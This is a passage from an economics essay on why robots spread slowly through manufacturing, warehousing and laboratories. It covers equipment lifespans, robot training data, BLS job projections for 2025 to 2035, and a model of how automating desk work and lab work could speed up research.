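Equipment lasts a long time too. If machines last 15 years and firms replace them only when they wear out, about a third will be new after five years and two thirds after ten. A firm can update its office software overnight, but it won't scrap a working production line unless the new one is much cheaper to run. If each new robot eliminates three jobs, installations at the 2024 rate would eliminate about 100,000 American manufacturing jobs a year, or 0.8 percent of the total. This estimate is probably too high, since some new robots replace old ones.

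The shortage of training data for robots may be easing. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the forces and movements in billions of hours of manual work. Companies now collect such records by having people guide robots by hand or remotely. In November 2025 the startup Generalist reported training a model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, equal to about 135 years of full-time work. The data will help less with tasks such as repairing old boilers if few of those hours include them.

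In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS expects these limits to hold. From 2025 to 2035, it projects a 3.1 percent rise in transport and warehousing jobs and a 0.4 percent fall in production occupations, compared with a 4 percent fall in office and administrative support. BLS assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and says its methods would probably fail if progress became much faster. Its projections for 2014 to 2024 underestimated transport and warehousing, which they put at 3.2 percent of jobs in 2024; the actual share was 4.2 percent.

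### The same limits in laboratories and test factories

A large part of research depends on the same kinds of machines. Manufacturers do 52 percent of private research in the US, according to the National Association of Manufacturers. Some of it is design work at a computer, but a company with a promising new battery also has to mix materials, assemble and test cells, and learn to produce them in bulk. A laboratory robot has to be worth its price, handle fragile objects, avoid spilling toxic chemicals and carry out procedures that few people have recorded. Meeting these requirements may be harder in a laboratory than in a warehouse, because an experiment may change every week, while warehouse work repeats the same movement thousands of times a day.

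Better robots would therefore speed up both production and research, and their value to research grows as AI lowers the cost of desk work. In Benjamin Jones's model, eliminating the cost of tasks that make up half of a research budget makes progress four times as fast. If AI did this for desk work and robots then eliminated half of the remaining costs, progress would be 16 times as fast as at the start. If robots came first and eliminated the same quarter of the original budget, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast.

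Some delays would remain even with perfect robots. Testing whether a battery survives 1,000 charges takes 250 days at four charges a day. Robots could test ten thousand designs at once, if someone paid for the equipment, but the first lifespan results would still take 250 days unless researchers found a reliable way to predict lifespan from fewer charges.
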